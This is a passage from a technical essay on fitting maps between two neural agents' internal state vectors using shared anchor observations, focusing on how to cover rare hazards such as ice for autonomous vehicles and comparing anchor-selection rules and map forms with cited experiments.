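| Both together | 0.28% | 0.000055% |

The second row favours the higher rate by about 15 to 1, which produces the factor of 5.5. But the first row favours the lower rate by about 79,000 to 1, because humanity would rarely last 22 periods in the more dangerous world. Together, the two rows favour the lower rate by about 5,000 to 1. Two heads in 22 tosses would favour a coin with a 1/11 chance of heads over a fair one by exactly the same ratio, because the chance of surviving two eruptions is Q² in both worlds and cancels out. Thomas calls focusing on the second row a form of base-rate neglect.

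Thomas argues that the first row should count even though no human could have observed humanity's extinction. Thomas imagines a Martian who would have been around to see life on Earth end. The Martian can clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human with the same information about Earth differs from the Martian only in knowing "I am the human", which Thomas argues has no bearing on how often fatal eruptions happen.

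*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a blog post, reaches a similar conclusion about the Cold War. It supposes that the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing human extinction, each equally likely beforehand. The chance of survival was 1% in the first case and 90% in the second, so survivors should give the first case a probability of 1/91, or about 1.1%. The post gets this answer from both of the usual rules for reasoning about one's place among observers. One rule treats you as a random observer within whichever world is real, while the other also gives more weight to worlds with more observers.

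Defenders can recover a shadow only with further assumptions. Suppose there are many inhabited planets, and we treat ourselves as randomly chosen from only the observers who live after the danger has passed. Then we were certain to find ourselves on a planet that survived, so our survival is no evidence about the risk. The 2010 paper doesn't argue for restricting the sample this way, and a different choice of observers would give a different answer. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the shadow but estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens Earth's expected habitable future by only one or two orders of magnitude. Thomas also relies on a contestable assumption, that people should match their confidence to known chances in ordinary cases, even when the outcome affects how many people exist. Still, the critics seem to have the better argument, at least about the simple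 model that produces the 5.5.

The factor of 5.5 is correct, however, for an operator who only reads the logs of vehicles that come home. Suppose 500 of 1,000 vehicles meet ice and 50 of those survive. The operator receives 550 logs, and one in 11 contains ice, although half the vehicles met it. Some vehicles were bound to return from a fleet this large, so the existence of logs is little evidence about the risk. Thomas gives a similar example of a researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. An operator who also counts the 450 missing vehicles can correct the estimate.

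A long record without fatal events can be good evidence that they are rare. But it contains no state vectors from such events to use as anchors, so it gives no evidence about how to translate those vectors.

### Near misses, simulations and written accounts

Two agents that have never both been through a dangerous event may still have both experienced something close to it, most obviously a near miss. Near misses are far more frequent than disasters. Liu and Feng cite a rate of about two disengagements per 100,000 miles for automated test vehicles in California in 2021. A disengagement occurs when the automated system hands over control or the human driver takes it. If these vehicles had fatal crashes at the same rate as human drivers, there would be about 2,000 disengagements for every fatal crash, though many disengagements are harmless.

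A few near misses can improve a map considerably. With the 100 ordinary anchors, a grip of −3 had a leverage of 9. Ten near misses at a grip of −1.5 would raise the sum of squared grips from 1 to 23.5, reducing that leverage to 9/23.5, or about 0.38. They would also help exclude the nonlinear rule T(g) = g − g³/9, which turned a grip of −3 into normal grip. At −1.5, that rule differs from the correct one by 0.375, well above a recording error of 0.1.

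This works if the dangerous state is a stronger version of the near miss, but it may not if a different kind of behaviour starts between the two. For example, a tyre loses grip gradually and then starts to slide, and A may represent sliding along a direction that doesn't vary in near misses. Liu and Feng want to train driving systems on both crashes and near misses, because a system has to learn what leads to a crash and what avoids one.

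Simulation lets engineers put both agents through the same scene, so they can make s(x) as high as they like for anything the simulator can produce. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) measures danger by the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive and estimates how often this falls below a safety threshold. Sarkar and Czarnecki generate new traffic situations from a model of drivers with limited rationality. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained simulated road users only on the safety-critical moments of each drive. They reported that the resulting tests measured a vehicle's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would.

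However, a simulator contains only what its builders put into it, and Liu and Feng warn that errors in modelling other road users open a gap between simulation and reality. Suppose the simulated ice looks slightly wrong to the vehicles' cameras. The map might then match A's state vectors to B's perfectly on simulated ice, while real ice produced state vectors unlike those it was fitted on. B also won't learn to slow down from simulated ice if it sees it only after its training is over.

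Written accounts are a third source of indirect experience. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots report incidents, so that other pilots can learn from situations they have never faced. Two language models trained on much the same text will both have accounts of plane crashes and reactor accidents in their training data. These accounts are still a selective record, because the people who write them are mostly survivors who noticed that something had gone wrong.

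Shared reading is probably enough for a translation map if the states to translate also come from reading. But a state produced by reading about ice may not resemble one produced by driving on it. As with the ARC questions, anchors can cover the right subject without including the kind of state that needs translating.

Any of these substitutes is good enough if it moves both agents' state vectors in the same directions as the real event does, and if the relation between the vectors doesn't change between the substitute and the real event. A handful of real events may be enough to check this, even if they are far too few to fit a map.

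### Dangerous situations that are common

Many dangerous situations are common. A van in a city may pass cyclists at close range every few minutes, and a small error in its estimate of the gap could kill someone. In the earlier example with 1,000 anchors, 200 came from wet roads with low grip. For common dangers like these, the operator may already have enough anchors, and can measure the map's error on them directly.

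How rare a danger is also depends on whose experience is counted. At a rate of one fatal crash every 100 million miles, a single vehicle is unlikely ever to have one, yet around 40,000 people die on roads in the United States each year. Black ice may never occur in B's warm city, but it is common for months of the year in northern Finland. Many recordings of such dangers may exist, but they may be held by different companies or come from vehicles that B has never been paired with. Persuading the owners to share them could well be easier than waiting for B to encounter ice.

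## Choosing anchors that cover rare and dangerous states

An operator can collect anchors in icy conditions instead of waiting for ice to appear in the shared observations. A workable procedure has six steps, and the first three need data only from vehicle A.

1. List the hazards.
2. Find the directions in which each hazard moves A's state vector.
3. Measure how well the present anchors cover those directions.
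4. Find ways to obtain paired observations of the hazards.
5. Choose which pairs to pay for.
6. Refit the map and measure again.

### From hazards to directions

Many industries already do the first step, which they call hazard analysis. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, a team goes through each quantity in a system and asks what would happen if there were none of it, more of it or less of it. For a delivery vehicle, the team might list ice, spilled diesel, wet leaves and gravel under "less grip", and a child running out between parked cars under "less distance".

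*xMICD* (2026) uses expert categories in a similar way. It represents medical codes by their similarity to anchors, and one option is to use the most central code from each established clinical grouping as an anchor. Choosing anchors this way would be risky for hazards, because the most central example of a slippery road is probably a wet one. The operator should therefore list ice separately.

Grip has its own coordinate in the vehicle example, but the coordinates in a real network aren't labeled. To find the direction that corresponds to a hazard, an engineer can take two recordings from A that differ in little besides the hazard, such as the same road wet and frozen, and subtract one state vector from the other. It's safer to look at the differences from many pairs than to rely on a single average, because ice on a bend and ice on a straight road may move the vector in different directions.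 If the vector hardly moves, A doesn't represent the hazard, and no anchor will help.

### Five icy anchors or a thousand ordinary ones

For the third step, the operator can compute the leverage of each hazard, which measures how poorly the anchors cover it. With the 100 ordinary anchors, the diagonal entries of X′X are 100, 100 and 1. An ordinary anchor adds 0.01 to the third entry on average, and an anchor at a grip of −3 adds 9. So 1,000 more ordinary anchors raise that entry from 1 to 11, while five anchors at −3 raise it to 46.

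| Hazard | A's state vector | Leverage now | With 1,000 more ordinary anchors | With five anchors at grip −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| child runs out | (0, −4, 0) | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| heavy rain at speed | (1, 0, −1) | 1.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| slippery road | (0, 0, −3) | 9 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| black ice | (0, 0, −6) | 36 | 3.27 | 0.78 |

The five anchors reduce the standard deviation of the noise in the slippery-road translation from 3σ to about 0.44σ. The operator would need another 4,500 ordinary anchors to get the same result.

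Anchors in rare states also provide evidence about the shape of the relation, which ordinary anchors can't do, however many there are. For example, the rule T(g) = g − g³/9 is wrong by 3 at −3. However, five anchors at −3 can't rule out a rule that is correct at 0 and −3 but wrong in between. Placing them at −1, −2, −3, −3 and −3 would help, and the leverage would be only slightly higher (0.27).

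The vehicles have only one poorly covered direction. If the listed hazards moved A's vector in twenty independent directions, the same treatment would require about 100 hazard anchors.

### Where hazard anchors come from

In a staged test, both vehicles drive over the same slippery surface on a closed track, so the sensor readings come from a real loss of grip. The two vehicles' readings may not be a valid pair if the surface changes between runs, for instance because the first vehicle polishes the ice.

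A less obvious problem is the track itself. Suppose A has a fourth coordinate that is 1 on the test track and 0 everywhere else, and the five staged anchors are the only ones from the track. Low grip and the track then always coincide, so the map can attribute B's response to either. The part of X′X for these two coordinates has 46 and 5 on the diagonal and −15 off it, which makes the leverage of a slippery public road

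9 × 5 / (46 × 5 − 15²) = 9

This is what it was before the tests. An easy remedy is to add five more anchors from the same track with normal grip, which lowers the leverage to 90/235, or about 0.38.

Replaying A's log of a skid through B's encoder is safer, and the timing is exact because both networks receive the same recording. But if B normally estimates grip partly from its own wheels and is parked in a garage during the replay, it may register normal grip. The resulting pair would match a grip of −3 in A to a grip of 0 in B, which is worse than having no pair.

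Near misses provide real events for both vehicles, but pairing their readings by time requires their clocks to agree. If grip falls from 0 to −3 within half a second, a clock difference of 0.1 seconds makes the paired values differ by 0.6, six times the recording error assumed earlier. The same clock difference would hardly matter on an ordinary road, so it may have gone unnoticed. If B follows A, it also reaches the ice later, so even readings taken at the same moment may not match.

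Written descriptions work as anchors only for agents that read, such as language models. Both agents can read the same text, so the pairing is exact. But whoever writes up an accident knows how it ended. A report might mention ice in its first line when the driver had to infer it from a twitch of the steering wheel, so anchors made from such reports may miss the driver's uncertainty.

Simulation can break the pairing between agents' states, and this is hardest to notice when the agents agree in the simulator but disagree on the real event. Suppose the simulator gives both vehicles the same tyres, but B's real tyres are worse. On simulated ice, A and B both record a grip of −3, so the fitted map leaves grip unchanged. On real ice where A records −3, B would record −6. The map still gives B a value of −3, so B brakes too late.

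Here the map learned a relation that the simulator's builders created. A thousand simulated anchors at −3 reduce the leverage to 0.001, and the map passes any test on held-out simulated ice. Only a comparison with reality can reveal the fault. If the operator can't produce real ice, both vehicles can at least drive a real wet road and a simulated copy of it. If the relation between their grip coordinates differs between the real and simulated roads, there is little reason to trust the simulator on ice.

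### Choosing among candidates

Suppose A's log contains 10,000 moments, ten of them at a grip of −3, and the operator can afford to pair five. Speed and distance follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The common selection rules would choose very differently:

| Rule | What it optimises | Slippery moments among the five |
|---|---|---|
| random | nothing; it reproduces the log's proportions | 0.005 on average |
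| cluster centres | a small average squared distance from each moment to its nearest anchor | 0 |
| farthest point | a small maximum distance from any moment to its nearest anchor | about 1 |
| D-optimal | the determinant of X′X | 5 |
| hazard quota | coverage of the hazard list | as many as the operator decides |

Clustering doesn't give the slippery moments their own cluster because there are so few of them. Separating them would lower the total squared distance by about 90, while splitting the ordinary moments by speed would lower it by thousands. *DriftXpress* (2026), which compares such rules for an image generator, notes that k-means, the usual clustering method, puts more points where the data are dense.

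The farthest-point rule repeatedly adds the moment farthest from all the anchors chosen so far. If it starts from an uneventful moment, it would probably pick extremes of speed and distance first, since a deviation of 4 in speed is larger than a deviation of 3 in grip. The choice also depends on units. If A recorded grip on a scale ten times smaller, the slippery moments would be only 0.3 away and the rule would not pick them.

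D-optimal design chooses the anchors that make the determinant of X′X as large as possible. Adding an anchor with state vector z changes the determinant to

det(X′X + zz′) = det(X′X) × (1 + z′(X′X)⁻¹z)

The last term is the leverage of z, so a program that adds one anchor at a time picks the candidate with the highest leverage. Adding the first slippery moment multiplies the determinant by 10, while adding an average ordinary moment multiplies it by 1.03. Even at the fifth pick, a slippery moment has a leverage of 0.24, probably more than any extreme of speed in the log. Units don't matter here, as *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models* (2022) points out for a closely related measure that physicists use.

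Physicists use this measure to fit interatomic potentials, formulas that predict the energy of a group of atoms. Each training example requires a slow quantum-mechanical calculation, much as each hazard anchor requires a staged test. *Active learning of linearly parametrized interatomic potentials* (2016) keeps an active set of examples and computes the extrapolation grade, the factor by which the determinant would grow if a new arrangement of atoms replaced one of them. Computing the grade doesn't require the slow calculation, just as computing leverage doesn't require B. *The MLIP package* (2020) describes software that collects every arrangement above a chosen grade during a simulation, so that physicists can run the slow calculation on those and add them to the training set.

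*Automated atomistic simulations of dissociated dislocations with ab initio accuracy* (2023) treats a grade up to 1 as interpolation, up to 2 as accurate extrapolation, up to 10 as still reliable, and anything higher as risky. If the active set for the vehicles had one anchor along each coordinate, with the grip anchor at 0.3, a slippery road would have a grade of 10 and black ice a grade of 20. (Thresholds that work for atoms may not suit vehicles.)

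A high grade also doesn't always mean a large error. In *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), this kind of check flagged over 99% of the test configurations as outside the training distribution, but many individual atoms with grades above 1 had very low errors. An operator who always picks the candidate with the highest leverage will therefore use some anchors on states the map already translates well.

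The determinant also treats all directions alike. Adding a thousand ordinary anchors would multiply it by 1,331, while adding five slippery ones would multiply it by only 46, even though the slippery ones cover ice much better. A smear on A's camera could have as much leverage as ice if it were equally rare. I therefore expect the hazard list and the formula to work best together, with the operator picking the candidates that most reduce the highest leverage on the list.

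### Weights

An operator who oversamples hazards also has to decide how much weight to give each anchor. If the relation between A and B is linear everywhere and the recording noise is the same everywhere, equal weights are best. Otherwise, the choice of weights determines which states the map will translate wrongly.

Suppose B's grip equals A's on ordinary roads but is twice as large on ice, so that −3 should become −6. With equal weights, the 100 ordinary and five slippery anchors give

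w = (1 × 1 + 2 × 45) / 46 ≈ 1.98

which translates −3 as −5.9. A typical ordinary deviation of 0.1 becomes 0.2, an error no larger than the recording noise. Now suppose the operator restores natural frequencies, and one moment in 10,000 is slippery. Each slippery anchor then gets a weight of 0.002, w falls to 1.08, and the map translates −3 as −3.2. The correction has undone the oversampling. Weights should reflect how much harm an error would do as well as how often the situation occurs.

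Giving each of the five anchors a weight of 20 doesn't turn them into 100 anchors, so the operator should keep computing leverage from five.

### Experiments on anchor selection

Moschella and colleagues made an early comparison of selection rules in the paper that introduced relative representations. They used 300 anchors for two models of English words and 500 for two image networks. The rank score in the table is 1 if the correct item is always the closest match and 0.5 if it is always the second closest. Each figure is for one direction of comparison.

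| Anchors | Words: rank score | Words: cosine | Images: rank score | Images: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| farthest point | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| cluster centres | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 most frequent words | 0.84 | 0.85 | – | – |

The differences were mostly small, and Moschella and colleagues considered random selection good enough. It is still a common default, and *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) uses it in its main experiments. The last row is closest to the operator's situation because its anchors came only from common words, excluding the 400 most common, which are mostly words like "the". The rank score fell by 0.10 in this direction but only 0.01 in the other. These are averages over all the words tested, so they don't show whether the score fell most for rare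 words.

In *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization*, Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino and colleagues (2024) grouped one network's state vectors into one cluster per anchor, drew five images from each cluster, and averaged their state vectors to get the anchor. For the other network, they averaged its vectors for the same five images. These anchors outperformed randomly selected ones in almost all of their experiments. But their 100,000 images were split equally among 200 classes, so there was no rare class to miss. Averaging could also dilute a hazard. For example, one moment at a grip of −3 and four at 0 average to −0.6.

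Anchors can also be learned. In *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) made each anchor a weighted average of many shared observations and trained the weights, which are the same for every network. They also replaced cosine similarity with a measure that adjusts for how much the vectors vary in each direction. In one test, they trained a classifier on one image network's similarity scores and applied it to another's. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 56.7 with random anchors and cosine similarity to 78.6, close to the 81.6 of a classifier trained on the second network's own vectors. When they matched sentences between the language models TinyLlama and GPT-2, the share of sentences whose top match was correct rose from 0.5% to 93.4%.

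The large gains in accuracy appeared only when learned anchors were combined with a different similarity measure. With cosine similarity, learned anchors did about as well as random ones. More importantly for the operator, a learned anchor is a weighted average of shared observations, so it can't lie outside their range. If every shared observation has a grip between −0.3 and 0.3, so will every learned anchor.

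In *ERA*, Chivukula, Wang and Yoon (2026) translate search queries from one text model's format into another's, motivated partly by rare topics. Every anchor costs money because the first model has to process it. They argue that if 900 of 1,000 documents are near-duplicates, about 90 of 100 random anchors are wasted on them. They compared random and farthest-point selection by scoring, from 0 to 1, how well the search results matched the target model's own. With 400 anchors, farthest-point selection raised the score from 0.361 to 0.568 on a collection of arguments, but lowered it from 0.298 to 0.250 on a collection of scientific papers. They attribute the drop to isolated outliers that used up some of the anchors. Each figure comes from a single training run.

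This is the best evidence so far that the choice of anchors can greatly affect a fitted map, but these scores are also averages over all queries. Chivukula and colleagues examined hard queries separately, but only with randomly chosen anchors. In a different application, *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) also found random selection better than farthest-point selection at small budgets. None of these studies tested whether a selection rule improves the translation of rare states. The case for hazard anchors therefore depends on the arithmetic above and on experiments such as the nine-domain one, where adding a domain to the anchors restored the fit in that domain.

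### Refitting and measuring again

After collecting the anchors, the operator refits the map and recomputes the leverage of every hazard on the list. Keeping at least one icy anchor out of the fit is worthwhile because it can reveal a gross error, although one event is weak evidence that the map works. Fitting with four icy anchors instead of five raises the leverage of the slippery road only from 0.20 to 0.24.

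The operator should also check what B does with the translation. In *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation*, Yang and Feng (2026) fitted maps between two versions of a system that summarises a year of satellite data for each patch of land in 128 numbers. They then fed translated vectors from a new group of sites to a land-cover classifier built for the newer version. A map fitted on other sites gave 59.7% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for one fitted within the new group. Yet the less accurate map produced vectors closer to the correct ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.902 compared with 0.875.

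The result supports Yang and Feng's recommendation to collect anchors near the place of use. The support isn't strong, because there were only four test sites and the two maps used different numbers of anchors. Yang and Feng say that nobody has yet tried adding a few local pairs to the original map's anchors, which would be the experiment most like adding five icy anchors.

### Unlisted hazards and dangerous anchors

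A hazard list contains only the hazards people thought to include. The operator can set aside part of the budget for people to review moments in A's log that have high leverage but match nothing on the list. Some will just show a smeared camera lens, but one might show a new kind of road surface that nobody knew was slippery. This review can't find hazards that A has never encountered or doesn't represent.

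Some observations are too expensive or dangerous to produce, but a linear map lets the operator cover a dangerous combination without staging it. With five slow drives over ice and the usual fast drives on dry roads, a fast drive over ice, (3, 0, −3), has a leverage of only 9/100 + 9/46, or about 0.29. This assumes that speed and grip contribute separately to B's state, which may well be false for a skidding vehicle. For language models, the anchor itself may be hazardous, since someone has to write and store the text about weapons that both models will read.

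When every anchor carries a risk, the operator may want to stop early. The first anchor at −3 reduces the leverage of the slippery road from 9 to 0.9, and the next four reduce it to 0.47, 0.32, 0.24 and 0.20.

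## Choosing the form of the map and what it is fitted to match

Even well-chosen anchors will leave some directions poorly covered. Before fitting, the engineer chooses what form the map can take and what it should match, and these choices largely determine the translation along those directions. They may make little difference on ordinary roads, so it's easy to make them out of habit.

### What each form returns on a slippery road

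This example uses the same 100 ordinary anchors, where X′X has 100, 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and ignores recording noise for now. The table gives the grip that B receives when A records −3. In the last column, B's grip equals A's, but grip was exactly normal at every anchor.

| Form of map | B's grip equals A's | B's grip is twice A's | Grip never varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| least squares, smallest entries | −3 | −6 | 0 |
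| ridge regression, penalty 10 | −0.27 | −0.55 | 0 |
| orthogonal | −3 | −3 | −3 or 3 |
| neural network | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |

In the earlier coverage example, ridge regression with a penalty λ of 1 kept only half of the loss of grip. With a penalty of 10, it keeps 100/(100 + 10), or 91%, of a change in speed but only 1/(1 + 10), or 9%, of a change in grip. A slippery road then looks like an ordinary one.

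A careful engineer could easily choose this penalty, because the usual method is to try several values of λ and keep the one with the smallest error on held-out anchors. If B's recordings have noise with a standard deviation of 1, raising λ from 0 to 10 lowers the mean squared error of the translation on ordinary roads from 0.09 to about 0.075. It even lowers the expected squared error in grip on the slippery road, from 9 to 7.5. But ridge almost always returns nearly normal grip on that road, whereas least squares overstates the loss of grip about as often as it understates it, and returns something milder than −0.27 in only about 18% of fits.

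If grip never varied, the anchors fix the first two columns of an orthogonal map as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The map must preserve distances, so its third column must have length 1 and be perpendicular to the other two, which leaves (0, 0, 1) or (0, 0, −1). The second choice turns a grip of −3 into 3, which is better than normal. Both choices fit the anchors equally well, so the sign depends on details of the software.

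Excluding reflections would leave only the correct column here, but nothing in training makes two networks use the same signs. If B represented a loss of grip as a positive number, excluding reflections would guarantee the wrong answer.

When more than one direction is uncovered, the anchors leave more than a sign undetermined. With u uncovered directions, an orthogonal map has u(u − 1)/2 free numbers. For two networks with 512-number state vectors and 300 anchors, that is at least 22,366, compared with 108,544 for an unrestricted linear map. The orthogonal map preserves the length of the deviation, so B would at least receive an unusual vector, though it might mean something else.

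Orthogonal maps make good use of slight variation in grip, because the anchors only have to determine the sign. With a noise level of 1, both least squares and the Procrustes method get the sign wrong in about one fit in six. When the sign is right, the orthogonal map returns a grip close to −3, while the least-squares values are widely scattered. But an orthogonal map can't change the scale, so if B's grip is twice A's, it returns −3 instead of −6, however many anchors the operator adds.

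Engineers often avoid this by rescaling each coordinate to have a variance of 1 over the anchors, then converting the result back to B's scale. However, recording noise adds to B's variance, so the rescaling can exaggerate any direction that barely varied over the anchors, even though the rotation itself is rigid. With noise of 0.1, B's grip has a standard deviation of 0.14 over the anchors, compared with 0.1 for A's, so −3 becomes −4.2. With noise of 1, it becomes about −30.

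A neural network can go wrong through a unit that is inactive at every anchor. Suppose no anchor has a grip below −0.3 and the network computes

T(g) = g + k × max(0, −0.3 − g)

The second term is zero at all the anchors, so the error there doesn't depend on k, and k may keep its random starting value. At g = −3, the second term is 2.7k, so the network returns −0.3 if k is 1 and 2.4 if k is 2.

Some maps limit how many independent directions can pass through. A map restricted to two directions would probably drop grip, which varies least. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of such bottlenecks between image networks, in which a direction's variance didn't correspond directly to how much information it carried. Variance is therefore a poor guide to which directions a map can drop.

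### Comparisons between forms

Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, compared several forms of map between pretrained networks. They trained a simple classifier on one network's state vectors, then tested it on vectors translated from another network. The table shows the classifier's average accuracy over pairs of networks for some of their datasets. The second column gives the accuracy without translation.

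| Data | No translation | Affine | Linear | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 100 classes | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| handwritten digits | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| questions by type (TREC) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the true relation between these networks is mostly orthogonal, because the narrowest and broadest forms of map did best. But the linear maps may have done worse because of how they were fitted. Every linear map is also an affine map, so the affine form can express any relation the linear form can. The researchers fitted the affine maps by gradient descent and the linear maps by exact least squares, which is especially sensitive to noise when there are about as many anchors as dimensions,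 as there were here. When they scaled every vector to length 1 instead of standardising each coordinate, the linear maps' accuracy on the TREC questions fell to 0.44, while the affine maps stayed at 0.82.

The best form of map also depended on the networks. For pairs of autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, affine maps came closer to the correct state vectors than orthogonal maps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 compared with 0.90 on handwritten digits. Csiszárik and colleagues found that orthogonal and least-squares maps between image classifiers performed equally well in later layers.

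None of this shows which form extrapolates best. Maiorca and colleagues drew their anchors uniformly from the same datasets they used for testing, so the anchors probably covered the test states well. The brain study by Haxby and colleagues tested orthogonal maps outside their anchors, and their rigidity didn't make up for narrow anchors. But that experiment didn't fit other forms to the same anchors.

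### The argument from convergence

A theoretical argument supports trusting a rigid map where there are no anchors. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. If the distance between any two situations were the same in both agents' representations, a combination of rotation, reflection and shift would relate their state vectors everywhere. An engineer could then fit this rigid map on ordinary roads and use it on icy ones.

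Even if the hypothesis is true, the anchors have to span all the directions, or the map could be the wrong reflection. The hypothesis is also about networks that have learned a great deal about the same world, and vehicle B has learned nothing about ice.

The evidence for convergence is also weaker than it first appeared. Gröger and colleagues used their permutation test to correct similarity scores for the chance agreement that large networks produce. They compared 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model on 1,024 images with matching text, and measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability. After correction, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance (the error that remains after the best orthogonal fit) and from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), another global measure.

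Models still tended to give items the same neighbours after the correction. The researchers measured this by finding each item's ten nearest neighbours in both models and calculating the share that the two lists had in common. The correlation of this score with capability stayed near 0.85. However, the distances to those neighbours didn't agree across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on which items are near each other. They present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis and caution that they can report whether there is evidence of convergence but can't prove or disprove it.

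*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, a reply from September 2026, argues that the important contrast is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. It compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the items. The trees' overlap also rose with capability after correction, which suggests that models agree about some global relations too. The agreement weakened when the researchers gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. When a 10% difference in length reduced a link's weight to about 0.39, the corrected scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees.

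Given those figures, the two models could still agree fairly well on distances. The neighbour scores at three settings are roughly what we would expect if the lengths of shared links differed by about 17% on average, and a map with errors of that size might be good enough for a vehicle. But this estimate covers only links that both models share, and most neighbours aren't shared.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute both results. They found that about 88% of the shared tree links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little evidence about global structure. They also argue that the correction can remove a real global trend. Gröger and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers before correcting it, and the amount they subtracted can grow with model size. In one family of language models, this changed the trend in CKA from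 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

For an engineer who wants to extrapolate, the level of agreement matters more than the trend. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap of ten nearest neighbours between vision and language models on everyday photographs and their captions. The overlap was 9% with 256 images and 0.85% with 16,384, compared with about 4% and 0.06% by chance. The models therefore have something in common, but most of their nearest neighbours differ. The larger set is a harder test because its neighbours are closer together. Pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting points kept nearly the same overlap as the set grew, so two similar networks may be much closer to the ideal.

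Networks trained on the same data can still differ in their internal distances. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders from different random starting points. Without regularisation, none of the 48 pairs agreed on distances at any finite sample size. The output layer can undo a stretch of the internal space, so the starting point determines the stretch. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the pairs agreed reliably once there was enough data. Whether a rigid map is appropriate can therefore depend on the training method, and more data won't necessarily help. In larger image networks, some of the researchers' predictions held and others failed.

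The convergence hypothesis gives little reason to trust a rigid map on ice, because these studies tested pictures and text, mostly of ordinary things, and none examined situations that only one of two agents had learned about. The relation between two networks can also vary by layer. Language models from different developers were linearly compatible only in the last one or two layers.

### One global map or many local ones

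If two agents agree about neighbours but not about distances, a natural response is to fit a separate map in each region. In the earlier example where B's grip equals A's on ordinary roads but is twice A's on ice, a single least-squares map roughly doubled grip deviations everywhere. Two local maps would have the correct coefficients, 1 on ordinary roads and 2 on ice.

Local maps need many anchors, though. If the operator divides 100 anchors among 20 regions, each map has only five. With three coefficients per output, the average leverage at the anchors rises from 0.03 to 0.6. The system also needs a rule for choosing between maps. At a grip of −1.5, the ordinary map returns −1.5 and the icy map returns −3, and an abrupt switch between them could make B brake erratically.

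If the agents agree about which states are neighbours, an even simpler method is to find the anchors nearest to A's state and return the average of B's vectors for them. The agents' distances don't have to match. But if no anchor has a grip below −0.3, the method can't return a grip lower than the lowest B recorded at those anchors, so B would always receive a plausible state, even when it was badly wrong.

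Local maps help when the relation bends and there are anchors on both sides of the bend. In a region without anchors, the operator still has to extrapolate using a map fitted elsewhere. It is unclear how often local maps are needed. In the nine-domain experiment with language models, one map fitted on all the domains did nearly as well as nine separate maps. It seems sensible to start with one map and divide it only if anchors from different regions show different relations.

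### Matching states or matching the task

So far, the fit has tried to bring translated vectors close to B's own, which is direct matching. Csiszárik and colleagues compared it with task loss matching, which trains the map so that the target network performs a task well. If h_B is the part of B's network that turns a state vector into an action, and y is the correct action, the two methods minimise

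direct matching: Σ ‖T(f_A(x)) − f_B(x)‖²

task loss matching: Σ loss(h_B(T(f_A(x))), y)

The engineer leaves both networks unchanged and adjusts only T.

Csiszárik and colleagues connected image networks that differed only in their random starting points. On ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, task loss matching came close to the target network's own accuracy. Direct matching by least squares did fairly well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others. An engineer who only wants the combined network to work would therefore prefer task loss matching.

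Task loss matching also has an advantage when one agent has never met a situation. The second formula doesn't contain f_B(x), so the operator needs only A's state on ice and the correct action, "brake". Ice doesn't have to be a shared observation. If B has no state that means "ice", direct matching has no useful target, but task loss matching might find some other state that makes B brake.

The disadvantage is that a task says less about the map than a state vector does. Suppose B brakes in proportion to

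speed − distance − grip

For a slippery road, the correct translation (0, 0, −3) gives a braking score of 3. The vector (3, 0, 0), which means high speed on a road with normal grip, also gives 3, so task loss matching doesn't favor the correct translation. In this example, braking data can determine only three combinations of the map's nine entries, even if the anchors cover every direction. The other six degrees of freedom don't affect braking but may affect steering, so B could brake correctly on the ice while steering as if the road were dry.

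Task loss matching can therefore succeed even when the matched representations don't correspond in meaning. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) tested how often this happens. Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10, each from a different random starting point. They connected layers with affine maps, both within the same network and between networks, and used the combined network's accuracy to measure how similar the two layers were.

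Within a single network, every layer should be most similar to itself. Direct matching correctly identified every layer as most similar to itself, but task loss matching did so for only 51 of 80 ResNet layers (63.75%) and 29 of 120 transformer layers (24.17%). Training started from the direct-matching solution, which leaves a layer unchanged when it is matched to itself, so the errors arose as training adjusted the maps to improve accuracy.

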